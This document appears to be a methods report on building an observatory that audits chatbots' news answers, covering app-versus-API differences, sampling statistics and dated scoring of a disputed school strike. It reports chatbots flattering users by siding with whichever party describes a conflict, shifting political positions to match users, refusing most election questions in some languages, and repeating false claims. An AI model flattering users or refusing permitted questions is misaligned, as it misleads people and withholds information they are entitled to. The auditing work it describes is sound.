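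Chatbots do better in the app than through the API on some measures and worse on others, so no standard correction will turn API results into app results. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to measure how readily each flattered or sided with the user. The apps were generally more sycophantic. But when the researchers described a personal conflict from each side in turn, DeepSeek told both parties they were in the right in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43% in the app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that in long conversations the ChatGPT app running GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often as the same model did through the API.

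*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which tracked how chatbots scored a pseudo-scientific claim, reports the most worrying case for a continuous record. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the claim similar average scores through the API (74.8) and on the web (71.7). In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the web average had fallen to 5.5, with many answers of zero. An observatory that used only the API would have missed this change.

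### Testing chatbots on the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test to an observatory for breaking news. It shows both how well such a design can work and how easily the choice of route for collecting answers is overlooked. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected the top 15 stories from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, French for Africa, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned each service's daily stories into 25 multiple-choice questions in that service's language. One question asked which city would host the second round of US-brokered talks between Ukraine and Russia. Six models then answered all the questions in parallel with web search on, giving 12,600 answers in total.

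Four of the six models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6% and Grok 4 scored 95.0%, but such a small lead means little because Gemini wrote the questions. GPT-5 scored 85.0%. Multiple choice inflates these scores because the models can pick from a list. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day trial, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

Every model did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models wrote good Hindi but often retrieved English pages. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English sources gave 10% to 12%, and models answered with the English figure. Across all languages, more than 70% of errors arose because the search found the wrong page or nothing useful. Models that scored 88% to 96% on sound questions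 scored only 19% to 70% when the researchers added a false detail to the question.

Suzgun and colleagues reached the models through the API, with each company's own search tool switched on, although they present the study as a test of the production systems that hundreds of millions of people use, web interfaces included. Their prompts also stated the date and asked for sources, which few users do. In the app, routing software may skip the search, as probably happened when ChatGPT denied the raid on Caracas. With search off, the models in this study got only 51% to 61% right, which is a better guide to what users get when the app doesn't search. The study's daily design would suit an observatory well, but the observatory would have to run it in the apps.

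### Driving the app with software

AI Forensics' *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (2024) explains how to collect chatbot answers as users would see them. The non-profit, which investigates online platforms, built a system that submits questions to Microsoft's Copilot through the web page ordinary people use.

Researchers begin with prompt templates, such as a question about an election with a blank for the name of a party. Software fills the blank with every name or topic that fits the template's country and subject. In the first use, 119 templates and 512 names or topics produced 11,164 prompts across five languages. Open-source models translate the prompts, and people review the translations. Every template has a revision date, so the team can discard answers to a version with a typo.

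A scheduling program sends out the prompts, checks that each one has run the required number of times and can repeat the whole set at fixed intervals. A second program opens a browser, enters the prompt on Copilot's page and saves the full conversation with its sources. The browser connects through an internet address in the country the template specifies. AI Forensics uses residential addresses, the kind home broadband customers have, so that the visit resembles one from a local household. People then label the answers following written instructions, and AI Forensics recommends that a second person check each label.

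Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, used this kind of automated collection to study refusals before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They asked Copilot 100 questions in ten languages, twice each. Microsoft appeared to have added a filter that blocked election questions much more often in some languages than in others. Copilot refused 93% of the questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek, and 96% of those about the US election in English but only 20% in German. Gemini refused 98% of election questions, while ChatGPT answered most of them. Copilot's filter was apparently separate from the model, so testing the model alone through an API would probably have missed it.

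Three months later the team repeated some of the questions and found by chance that refusals had fallen from about 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. They had collected the first set automatically and typed the second by hand, which weakens the comparison, but the difference in method is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The same pattern can appear on geopolitical subjects. In a study by Urman and Makhortykh, Google's consumer chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English (cited in Timoneda, 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*).

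Stanusch and colleagues worked mostly from the Netherlands and used Dutch internet addresses wherever they could. Keeping the location fixed was a sensible way to isolate the effect of language, but it means their Greek figure describes the answers a Greek speaker would get in the Netherlands. A voter in Athens may have seen something else. To report what people in Greece see, an observatory should ask in Greek from a Greek address. Asking a smaller number of Greek questions from a Dutch address would show how much location matters.

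Automated collection is slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection, and stopped for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit. At that pace, asking 50 questions in ten languages with five repeats would take 50 hours per chatbot. The software also needs repair whenever a company redesigns its page, and the terms of service may forbid automation.

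Even a successful visit doesn't capture everything. ChatGPT doesn't show logged-out users which model answered them, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had to ask it and couldn't verify the reply. They recovered some hidden details, including full link addresses, by saving the data the page exchanged with the company's servers as well as the visible text.

### Typing by hand and collecting donations

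Hand-typing suits small panels and products that block automation. Stanusch and colleagues used it for Gemini and ChatGPT, with 100 questions, a clean browser and a new conversation each time. An automated observatory can also use it as a check. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, advise anyone who tests a programmed copy of a chatbot to run at least a small manual audit of the real one. The same advice applies to software that reads web pages. If staff type twenty questions per round and the answers differ greatly from those the software saved, something has probably broken.

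Donated conversations show what people with established accounts saw. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under EU data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then gave them to the researchers. Their conversations averaged six turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot logs. Many people evidently ask follow-up questions, which a panel of single questions does not test. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) drew on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, so the method can reach regions where more people are using chatbots for news.

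According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), these histories record when each message was created and which model wrote it. An observatory could therefore search them for answers from the first week of a war, even if it had collected nothing at the time. But it would have to protect very private material. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* studies what such logs can reveal about people's health.

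### Personalization

Memory is only one way a chatbot adapts to its regular users. *Offscript* (2025) lists four things that the leading companies let their chatbots draw on: instructions the user has written, past chats, a chosen style and personal details. Researchers can imitate some of these from outside. In an OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) explain how to reproduce written instructions through the API but say that outsiders can't perfectly simulate ChatGPT's memory.

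Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, avoided the problem by paying 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States $12 an hour to paste set questions into their own accounts and copy back the answers. When asked to recommend companies, a model queried through the API recommended Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in users' accounts. They attribute such differences to personalization, but some of the gap may come from the app itself, because they compared personalized apps with an API. Collecting answers from fresh accounts in the app as well would have separated the two effects.

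The team also simulated users in three ways, by giving the model random old conversations from WildChat, old conversations relevant to the question, or a short written profile of the user. The profiles tended to produce the most varied answers, sometimes more varied than the answers real users received. Simulated users are cheap and repeatable, but this result suggests that they can exaggerate the effect of personalization. With real users, the researchers asked only 13 questions because participants dropped out of longer surveys.

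#### Users who reveal their politics

To test how a user's politics affect chatbots' answers, Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. In most of them, the simulated user first chatted about a topic and revealed a randomly assigned view of it. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. In a comparison group, the user asked the question straight away. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing a view.

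On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time and adapted its position to the user. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives. Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude took a position in 35% of answers to strong conservatives and in about 3% of answers to other users. It always refused when the user had revealed nothing, so an observatory that used only fresh accounts would have recorded only refusals from Claude.

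The pattern was different for Catalan independence, the topic closest to a territorial dispute. Claude refused 96% of the time whatever the user believed, DeepSeek answered and mostly agreed with the user, and Grok leaned against independence with every user. On climate change and Nazism, where the evidence or the moral judgement is settled, five of the six models kept the same position with every user. This suggests that an observatory needs simulated users more for questions like who should govern Crimea than for questions like whether a massacre took place. But Timoneda tested the closed models through the API and the open ones on local machines, so the apps may behave differently.

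Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*. They asked seven models to agree or disagree with 70 political statements, under 12 ideological personas and once with no persona. The persona explained about 88% of the variance in the models' economic positions and 93% in their social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3%.

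The choice of chatbot can still matter to users. The personas were paragraphs in the system prompt that told the model what to believe, so the models were following an instruction to play a part. The researchers also chose personas from across the political range, which, as they acknowledge, partly guarantees that personas explain a high percentage of the variance. They point to another study that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, where the model explained more than 90% of the variance. Each percentage depends on what the researchers decided to vary. In Timoneda's conversations, where users simply stated their opinions, refusal rates on abortion ranged from 7% to 100% depending on the model.

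### Whose answer to record

A chatbot can give a range of answers to the same question, and that range depends on the kind of user, the product, the language, the location and the date. A finding such as "ChatGPT refused 20% of the questions" is therefore incomplete without these details. Another team could try to reproduce the finding if it were reported as "The free version of ChatGPT, logged out and asked in Polish from a Polish address in the first week of March, refused 20% of the questions."

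An observatory could make its results comparable by always using the same few simulated users. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) takes nine from the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters, and it separates the effect of a political label from that of a stated opinion. Those types would be little help in a dispute over Kashmir, so for geopolitical questions it makes more sense to define users by their relation to the conflict.

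Four simulated users would be enough to start with. The first is a newcomer who asks in the local language, from a local address, with no history. The second and third begin with a short fixed script, one expressing sympathy for each side. The fourth follows a script of the same length without taking a side, which shows whether answers shift because of the user's opinion or just because the conversation is longer. The newcomer should ask every question in every round. Since each extra user multiplies the number of queries, the other three could be used less often and only for questions about blame or rightful ownership.

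None of the four has a memory built up over years. Long-lived test accounts could partly fill that gap, but their memories would keep changing, which might change the answers. A better check would be to pay a few hundred real users once or twice a year to ask a dozen panel questions from their own accounts. If their answers differed widely from the newcomer's, readers would know that the regular results don't describe what everyone sees.

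## How many answers are needed, and how often

Two new users who ask a chatbot the same question, in the same language and from the same place, can still get different answers, because the software picks words partly at random. An observatory has to separate this random variation from real differences between chatbots and real changes over time. That takes enough questions, enough repeats of each question, and a sensible interval between rounds.

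### The same question, asked again

In October 2023, four people on the University of Bern's network typed the same 28 questions about Russian disinformation into Bing Chat, Google Bard and Perplexity. They worked at about the same time and opened a new conversation for each question (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024, *Stochastic lies*). Coders then compared each reply with an answer experts had agreed on in advance and marked the reply as a full match, a partial match, no match or no response.

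The marks for two runs of the same chatbot often differed. The share of questions with different marks ranged from 3% for two runs on Perplexity to 53%, or 15 of the 28, for two on Bing Chat. When asked whether Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, Bard told one person that it had not and another that this was a realistic possibility. Many of the differences may have been milder, since a full match in one run and a partial match in the other also counted as a difference.

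A follow-up study shows how easily this randomness can look like change. Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as information warriors?*, compared chatbot answers from October 2023 with answers to the same questions in May 2024, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Their 504 answers amount to one per question for each chatbot, language and round. In English, accuracy rose from 64% to 75% for Google's chatbot, from 46% to 64% for Microsoft's and from 61% to 96% for Perplexity. But the first study averaged four runs from October 2023 and found 73%, 56% and 64% for the same three chatbots. Measured from those averages, Google's gain shrinks from 11 points to 2 and Microsoft's from 18 to 8. Perplexity's is still 32 points, so that improvement was probably real.

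The same caution applies to the other languages. In Ukrainian, Google's accuracy fell from 96% to 61% after Gemini replaced Bard. That is a drop of ten questions out of 28, which is hard to attribute to chance. Gemini gave no relevant answer to about a fifth of the questions. Microsoft's fall from 64% to 54% is a drop of only three questions and could easily be noise.

Newer chatbots look steadier, at least in formats that leave little room for variation, such as the standard tests that Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran twice. Hanna and Hanna (2026), in *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs*, asked each of 11 models 20 times to rate 62 political statements in French from 1 to 4. For most models, the average political position settled within 5 to 10 runs, though LLaMA 3.1 and DeepSeek took longer. But a running average always flattens as runs accumulate, and a total over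 62 statements can hide swings on individual ones. Ratings varied most on subjects such as taxation, protectionism and multiculturalism.

Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, based on preliminary research for their own monitor. Simple arithmetic supports this range. If a chatbot gives a false answer one time in ten, four repeats have a 66% chance of missing it, and 20 repeats have a 12% chance. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the chatbot gets a question right half the time, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 11 percentage points.

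### Why repeats cannot replace questions

Twenty repeats show how a chatbot answers one question, but they say little about how it would answer a different one. Suppose an observatory asks Q questions, repeats each one R times and averages the scores. If the questions are a fair sample of those it might have asked, then:

variance of the average = B/Q + W/(Q × R)

B is the between-question variance, or how much the chatbot's underlying score differs from one question to the next. W is the within-question variance, or how much its answers to the same question vary by chance. The standard error is the square root of the total. Increasing the number of repeats, R, shrinks only the term containing W, so only adding questions reduces B/Q.

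Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which every answer scores 0 or 1 and the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. With the same values, an observatory that can afford 300 answers from one chatbot could spend them in these ways:

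| Questions | Repeats of each | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3.7 points |
| 30 | 10 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 30 | 9.4 points |

Even unlimited repeats of the ten questions would leave an error of 9.1 points.

Researchers who use the API can also suppress the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Miller advises against it. The model may then always answer correctly a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always answer incorrectly one it used to get right 40% of the time. This moves the noise from W into B, where repeats can't reduce it, and in one of Miller's examples B triples. Cen and colleagues set the temperature to zero for most models in their study of the 2024 US election so that others could reproduce the answers. That makes changes in a model easier to see, but it hides the range of answers that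 users might have seen.

Repeats are more useful for tracking a fixed panel of questions over time, because a question that was hard in one round will usually be hard in the next, and most of the between-question variance cancels out. With 30 questions, ten repeats each and a chatbot that hasn't changed, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of 8.2 points if the second round uses fresh questions and 3.3 points if it uses the same ones. Doubling the repeats on the same questions lowers the error to 2.4 points. The advice to repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times therefore suits an observatory tracking whether answers to its core questions have changed, but it is a poor use of money for one estimating a chatbot's accuracy about a war in general.

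Translations don't count as new questions either. Miller recalculated the standard error for a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

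### NewsGuard's test as a worked example

According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* page, each chatbot receives ten false claims, each worded three ways, for a total of 30 prompts. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers (three of 30) and Gemini in 16.67% (five of 30). These were the two best results that The Decoder reported from the test.

Both chatbots received the same prompts, so they can be compared prompt by prompt. The evidence for Claude would be strongest if Gemini also failed on all three prompts that Claude failed on. The chatbots would then differ on only two prompts, both in Claude's favour. If they were equally good, each of those prompts would be like a coin toss, and two tosses come up the same half the time. The chatbots would have to differ on at least six prompts, all in favour of the same one, for that probability to fall below 5%.

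Ranking many chatbots requires even more care. Eleven chatbots form 55 pairs, so even if all 11 were equally good, two or three pairs would appear to differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on the same 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about rank are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

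Pooling answers from several chatbots enlarges the sample, but by less than the raw count suggests, because the answers are not fully independent. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of 300 answers in August 2024 and 35% of 300 a year later. If those answers were independent, the rise would be 4.8 standard errors, far more than chance would produce.

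But each claim accounts for 30 of the 300 answers, and some false claims appear in many chatbots' answers. In NewsGuard's June 2025 *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) report that six of 11 chatbots repeated a false claim that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran during its war with Israel. Newspapers including The Telegraph had run the story, so chatbots that searched the web could all find the same error.

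The calculation needs the correlation between answers about the same claim, where 0 means the answers are unrelated and 1 means they always agree. The value used here, 0.2, is assumed rather than measured. With 30 answers per claim, this correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 29 × 0.2, or 6.8, so the 300 answers carry about as much information as 44 independent ones. The standard errors become 5.8 points for the first August, 7.2 for the second and 9.2 for the difference. The rise of 17 points is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. It would be 2.4 standard errors at a correlation of 0.1 and 1.5 at 0.3, so whether the rise passes the threshold depends on the assumed correlation.

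NewsGuard's other monthly results offer a rough check on the assumed correlation of 0.2. It reported rates of 18% in August and September 2024, 25% in October, 27% in November and 40% in December. In 2025 the rates were 31% in March, 28% in April and June, 20% in July and 35% in August. Their standard deviation, a measure of scatter, is 7.3 points. It would be about 2.6 points if the answers were independent and about 6.7 with a correlation of 0.2. The assumption therefore looks reasonable, though real changes in the chatbots, and the addition of an eleventh one in some months, will have added to the scatter.

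These rates also make the near-doubling less impressive, because the first five average 25.5% and the last five 28.5%, and the rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025 alone. The evidence that refusals declined is much stronger. NewsGuard found that the share of questions without a real answer fell from 31% to zero over the year, and most of the months in between fit that decline.

Giving all the chatbots the same claims makes comparisons between them more precise. The variance of the difference between two chatbots' scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which is higher when the two tend to score well or badly on the same claims. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across claims, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if each chatbot were given different claims. (Miller writes that it falls by a third, but the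 paper's own formula gives a half.) An observatory that used different claims for each chatbot would have to ask about twice as many to get the same precision.

NewsGuard can't get this benefit when it compares months, because it picks new claims for each edition. If it kept five of the ten claims for the next edition, it could compare results on those five directly across the two editions.

### How often to ask

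Existing projects use very different intervals. Cen and colleagues asked most of their questions daily, and Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman runs weekly. NewsGuard tested monthly when its monitor began and now describes it as quarterly, with editions for January and May 2026.

Some changes are too short for a monthly or quarterly test to catch reliably. In September 2025, AI Watchman recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals of prompts about abortion, and the rate returned to normal a week later. A monthly test would have had roughly a one in four chance of falling in that week, and a quarterly test about one in 13.

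Frequent rounds are of little use if each collects too few answers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) found overall refusal rates between 1.2% and 3.9% in the systems tested with AI Watchman. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 4%, an observatory needs about 1,100 independent answers in each round. About 80 would be enough to detect a fall from 40% to 20%.

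An observatory can get both frequency and precision by spreading its repeats over the month. If it can run 20 repeats of each question a month, it can ask each one five times a week instead of 20 times on one day. The monthly average will be at least as reliable, because answers collected within an hour may all draw on the same search results or be affected by the same temporary fault. The weekly figures will be noisier, but they will show roughly when a large change happened.

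Daily rounds seem excessive for questions such as who shot down flight MH17. To save money, Cen and colleagues asked some types of question only weekly, namely those about the models' own policies and 32 standard test questions unrelated to the election.

A weekly round is too slow for breaking news. A round held every Wednesday would have missed ChatGPT's denial of the raid on Caracas, because the denial was gone within two days. An observatory could prepare a short panel of questions for such events, with blanks for the names and places, asking whether the attack happened, who carried it out and how many people died. Staff would run it within hours of the event, then daily for perhaps two weeks, before moving the questions that still mattered into the weekly panel.

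Staff should decide in advance what triggers an extra round, since otherwise they may run one only when they already suspect that the chatbots are failing. They should also keep the results in a separate series, because adding them to the regular average would count weeks with difficult news several times and make the chatbots seem to be getting worse.

### What it costs

Cen and colleagues published an unusually detailed breakdown of their costs. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, they asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions, most of them daily. They spent $33,482 of their own money and used another $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. The largest share of their own spending, $13,779, went to Anthropic's models. Including credits, a request to OpenAI cost about 0.7 cents, and 1,000 web searches cost about a dollar. These figures exclude staff time and cover only API access, because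 testing the apps would have required new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from influencing the answers.

A weekly observatory could ask five chatbots 100 questions in ten languages, with five repeats, or 25,000 answers a week and 1.3 million a year. At 0.7 cents each, that would cost about $9,000 a year. But Cen and colleagues cut most answers off at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and most of their models didn't search the web. The cost would be higher if the model had to read 10,000 tokens of web pages and write 600 for each answer. At the rates they paid Anthropic, about $3 per million tokens read and $14 per million written, each answer would cost about 4 cents, for a total of about $50,000 a year. These are 2024 prices, and they differ widely between models, so the totals are only a rough guide to today's costs.

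The observatory's results would be fairly precise. Under Miller's assumptions, the change from one week to the next for one chatbot in one language would have a standard error of 2.6 points. Comparing one four-week period with the next would halve the standard error to 1.3 points. Four weeks would also give each question 20 repeats, which is in the middle of the range that Metaxa and Engler recommend.

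Collecting the answers through the apps removes the fee per answer, but it would take 100 hours a week for each chatbot at the pace Wang, Baumann and colleagues kept. Staff would probably cost more than the models with either method. Having people check just 5% of the answers, at three minutes each, would alone take more than 60 hours a week.

An observatory that has to save money should usually reduce how many times it repeats each question before it cuts the number of questions. Reducing the repeats from five to two eliminates 60% of the answers and raises the standard error of a chatbot's average score in one language from 3.4 to 4.1 points. Cutting the panel from 100 questions to 40 eliminates as many answers but raises the error to 5.4 points.

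## Scoring answers when the facts are disputed

The calculations so far assume that each answer already has a numerical score, but scoring is often the hardest step when events are contested. When asked who hit the school in Minab, a chatbot can name the right country but present one government's death toll as fact, or get every fact right but link only to state media. A single score would not distinguish these problems, so an observatory needs several scores for each answer.

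### What to score

| Category | What the coder records | An answer about Minab that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Whether checkable statements match what was known that day | Puts the school in Tehran |
| False claims | Whether the answer presents a known falsehood as true | Says Iran has Tomahawk missiles |
| Refusal | Whether the chatbot declined all or part of the question | Gives the death toll but won't discuss who was responsible |
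| Sources | Which sites the answer links to, and who runs them | Links only to Iranian state television |
| Attribution | Whether disputed claims carry the name of whoever makes them | Says 168 people died without saying who counted them |
| Balance | Whether the answer omits an account or evidence that matters | Reports that the White House rejected a UN finding but not what the finding was |

Software can list the links in an answer, and two coders will rarely disagree about whether an answer is a flat refusal. Balance takes the most judgement, because coders must decide which omissions matter. An observatory should publish the six scores separately, since an average would let politeness offset false statements.

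### Whether a refusal counts as a failure

How refusals are scored can reverse a ranking. Suppose chatbot A answers 65 of 100 questions correctly, repeats a false claim in 5 and refuses 30, while chatbot B answers 85 correctly, repeats a false claim in 15 and refuses none. A ranks higher if refusals carry no penalty, with 5 bad answers against 15, but B ranks higher if a refusal counts as much as a false claim, with 15 against 35. The order flips when a refusal counts as more than one third as bad as a false claim, because 5 + 30 × ⅓ = 15.

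NewsGuard's results for August 2024 and August 2025 show the same reversal over time. The chatbots' failure rate rose from 18% to 35% if only false claims count as failures, but fell from 49% to 35% if non-answers count too.

Caution also affects how models rank in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models matching requests about opposing topics in US politics, such as socialism and capitalism. One score measured whether the two answers used similar rhetoric, and another whether the model gave substantive help. A model that hedges everything does well on rhetoric and badly on helpfulness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Mistral Medium 3.5 on rhetoric (40.5% to 31.1%) but lower on helpfulness (72.8% to 82.9%). Their averages were nearly equal, at 56.6% and 57.0%.

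Whether a refusal is justified depends on what the chatbot could have known. Coders should distinguish a refusal such as "I can't discuss this" from "It isn't yet clear who did it", which is an answer and may be the correct one on the day of an attack. To judge whether it was correct, coders need to know what information was available that day.

### Reference answers with dates

A dated reference answer needs a source for every line and should separate established facts from each party's claims and from what is still unknown. For Minab, the reference answer would have changed substantially within two weeks.

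On 3 March 2026, three days after the strike, little was established except that something had hit a school and that many people had reportedly died, most of them children. Nobody outside Iran could yet establish whose weapon it was, why it hit a school or how many people it killed. Iran blamed the United States and Israel, neither of which had said it was responsible, according to The News' *What we know about air strike on Iran school* (2026). Malay Mail's *Israel says it is ‘not aware’ of deadly US-Israeli strike* (2026) reported that Israel's military said it was "not aware" of an Israeli or American strike there. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the United States "would not deliberately target a school" and referred reporters to the Pentagon (Al-Monitor, 2026). The only death counts came from Iran, whose Red Crescent reported 108 and whose state media later reported about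 170. The Times of Israel's *Responsibility unclear for strike on girls’ school* noted that Iran had not let foreign journalists visit the site.

By 11 March, the evidence pointed to the United States. *More Than 100 School Children Were Killed in Iran* (Wang and Hall, 2026) described a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting a clinic near the school on the day of the strike. Two munitions experts identified the missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have it. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that officers had used outdated data to choose the target. The Pentagon said it was still investigating (Ali and Stewart, 2026). President Trump had blamed Iran on 7 March. Two days later, he suggested that another country might have fired the missile and falsely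 claimed that Iran also had Tomahawks. Israel denied any connection to its operations, according to Space War. A representative of Iranian teachers' unions put the toll at about 175.

By 18 September, a UN fact-finding mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces hit the school and that the attack was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the building and been reckless about the risk that it was civilian. The Trump administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the Pentagon's findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The death toll was still uncertain. Iranian state media said 168, while Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties and tried to identify each victim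 by name, later put the minimum at 157.

The same answer would therefore get different marks on these dates:

| Answer | 3 March | 11 March | 18 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows who hit the school." | Right | Out of date, because it ignores the missile evidence | Wrong |
| "It was probably a US missile, though Washington hasn't confirmed it." | Ahead of the public evidence | Right | Right, but omits the UN finding |
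| "An Iranian missile hit the school." | Unsupported | Contradicted by the evidence | Contradicted by the evidence |
| "The US knew it was a school and bombed it anyway." | Unsupported | Unsupported | Goes beyond the UN finding of recklessness |

The second answer is hard to score for 3 March because it turned out to be true. It should still lose marks for that date, since a chatbot that blamed the United States for every unexplained explosion would have been right about Minab by luck. The observatory can add a separate hindsight score, but that measures how well the chatbot guessed.

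The fourth answer is close to Iran's position. Iran's Foreign Ministry argued in March that the school was an independent target and could not have been a lawful one. A chatbot reports this view accurately if it attributes it to Iran, but adopts one party's account if it states the view as fact. The UN mission agreed that the school was the intended point of impact, but this does not mean it found that the planners knew children were inside.

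Staff need a written rule for when a claim becomes established. They can't wait for the accused government to admit it, since the Pentagon had still published nothing by September. One report from unnamed officials shouldn't be enough either. The Times of Israel's *US probe said to indicate American forces likely launched strike* cites a Reuters report of 5 March that US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible for the Minab strike, but the public couldn't examine the evidence. Staff could reasonably record such a report as a claim, and call the claim "probable" once independent specialists have examined published evidence and agree. The claim about Minab would have met that standard by 11 March. For a day or two after each change, coders should accept both the old answer and the new one, because a chatbot can't find evidence before anyone publishes it.

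An answer that reports a death toll should give a range and say who did the counting. The figures for Minab went from 108 to about 170, then 175, then at least 157, so the latest figure was not always the highest. An answer that states any one of them as certain should lose marks for attribution, even if the number later proves right.

### Scoring by experts

If the same people write the reference answers and grade chatbots against them, they may favour answers that sound like their own. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) gave the two tasks to different groups. Specialists drafted or checked a one-paragraph description of each of 30 topics in 15 countries, including caste in India and the conflict in West Papua. In 2025, other experts used these descriptions as background to grade the free versions of eight chatbots.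 They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone, then averaged the four scores.

Grok had the highest average score, 4.59, followed by Gemini (4.35), ChatGPT (4.10), Perplexity (4.03), DeepSeek (3.78) and Meta AI (3.63). The chatbots mostly sounded neutral but scored lower for balance, averaging 3.38 for Peru and 3.50 for France and India. On West Papua, they tended to write about "long-standing tensions" without conveying the scale of the allegations against Indonesia's security forces. Topics involving corruption or historical memory averaged about 3.98 overall, compared with 4.13 for social policy.

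The overall grade rewards politeness too much, because neutrality and tone make up half of it. An answer that scores 5 on neutrality and tone but only 2 on factuality and balance averages 3.5. A blunt answer that scores 5 on factuality, 4 on balance, and 2 on neutrality and tone averages 3.25, though it should rank higher when the question is about a war.

The study gives no figure for how often its graders agreed, and the researchers acknowledge that another panel might have scored neutrality or balance differently. This uncertainty matters most when comparing countries. The published country averages for each quality are all multiples of one sixteenth, as they would be if each of eight chatbots received one whole-number grade on each of two topics. Spain's lead over France on balance, 3.94 to 3.50, would then be a total of seven points across 16 grades. If different experts graded the two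 countries, a slightly stricter panel for France could explain the whole gap. Having some experts grade answers about both countries would help separate strict grading from bad answers.

An observatory should have at least two people grade a sample of answers independently and report their agreement corrected for chance. Suppose two coders each mark 90% of answers as accurate. They would agree 82% of the time even if they assigned those marks at random. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, allows for this:

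kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 90% of answers when chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. That is much weaker agreement than 90% suggests, and it would be a reason to rewrite the coding instructions. Each category needs its own kappa, because coders can agree about refusals and still disagree about balance.

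#### Comparing worldviews

Some questions have no reference answer to grade against. *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ülgen, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) compared the positions of five models on international affairs: ChatGPT, Meta's Llama, the French model Mistral, and two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. Ülgen instructed each model to take a firm position in response to nine statements and one question.

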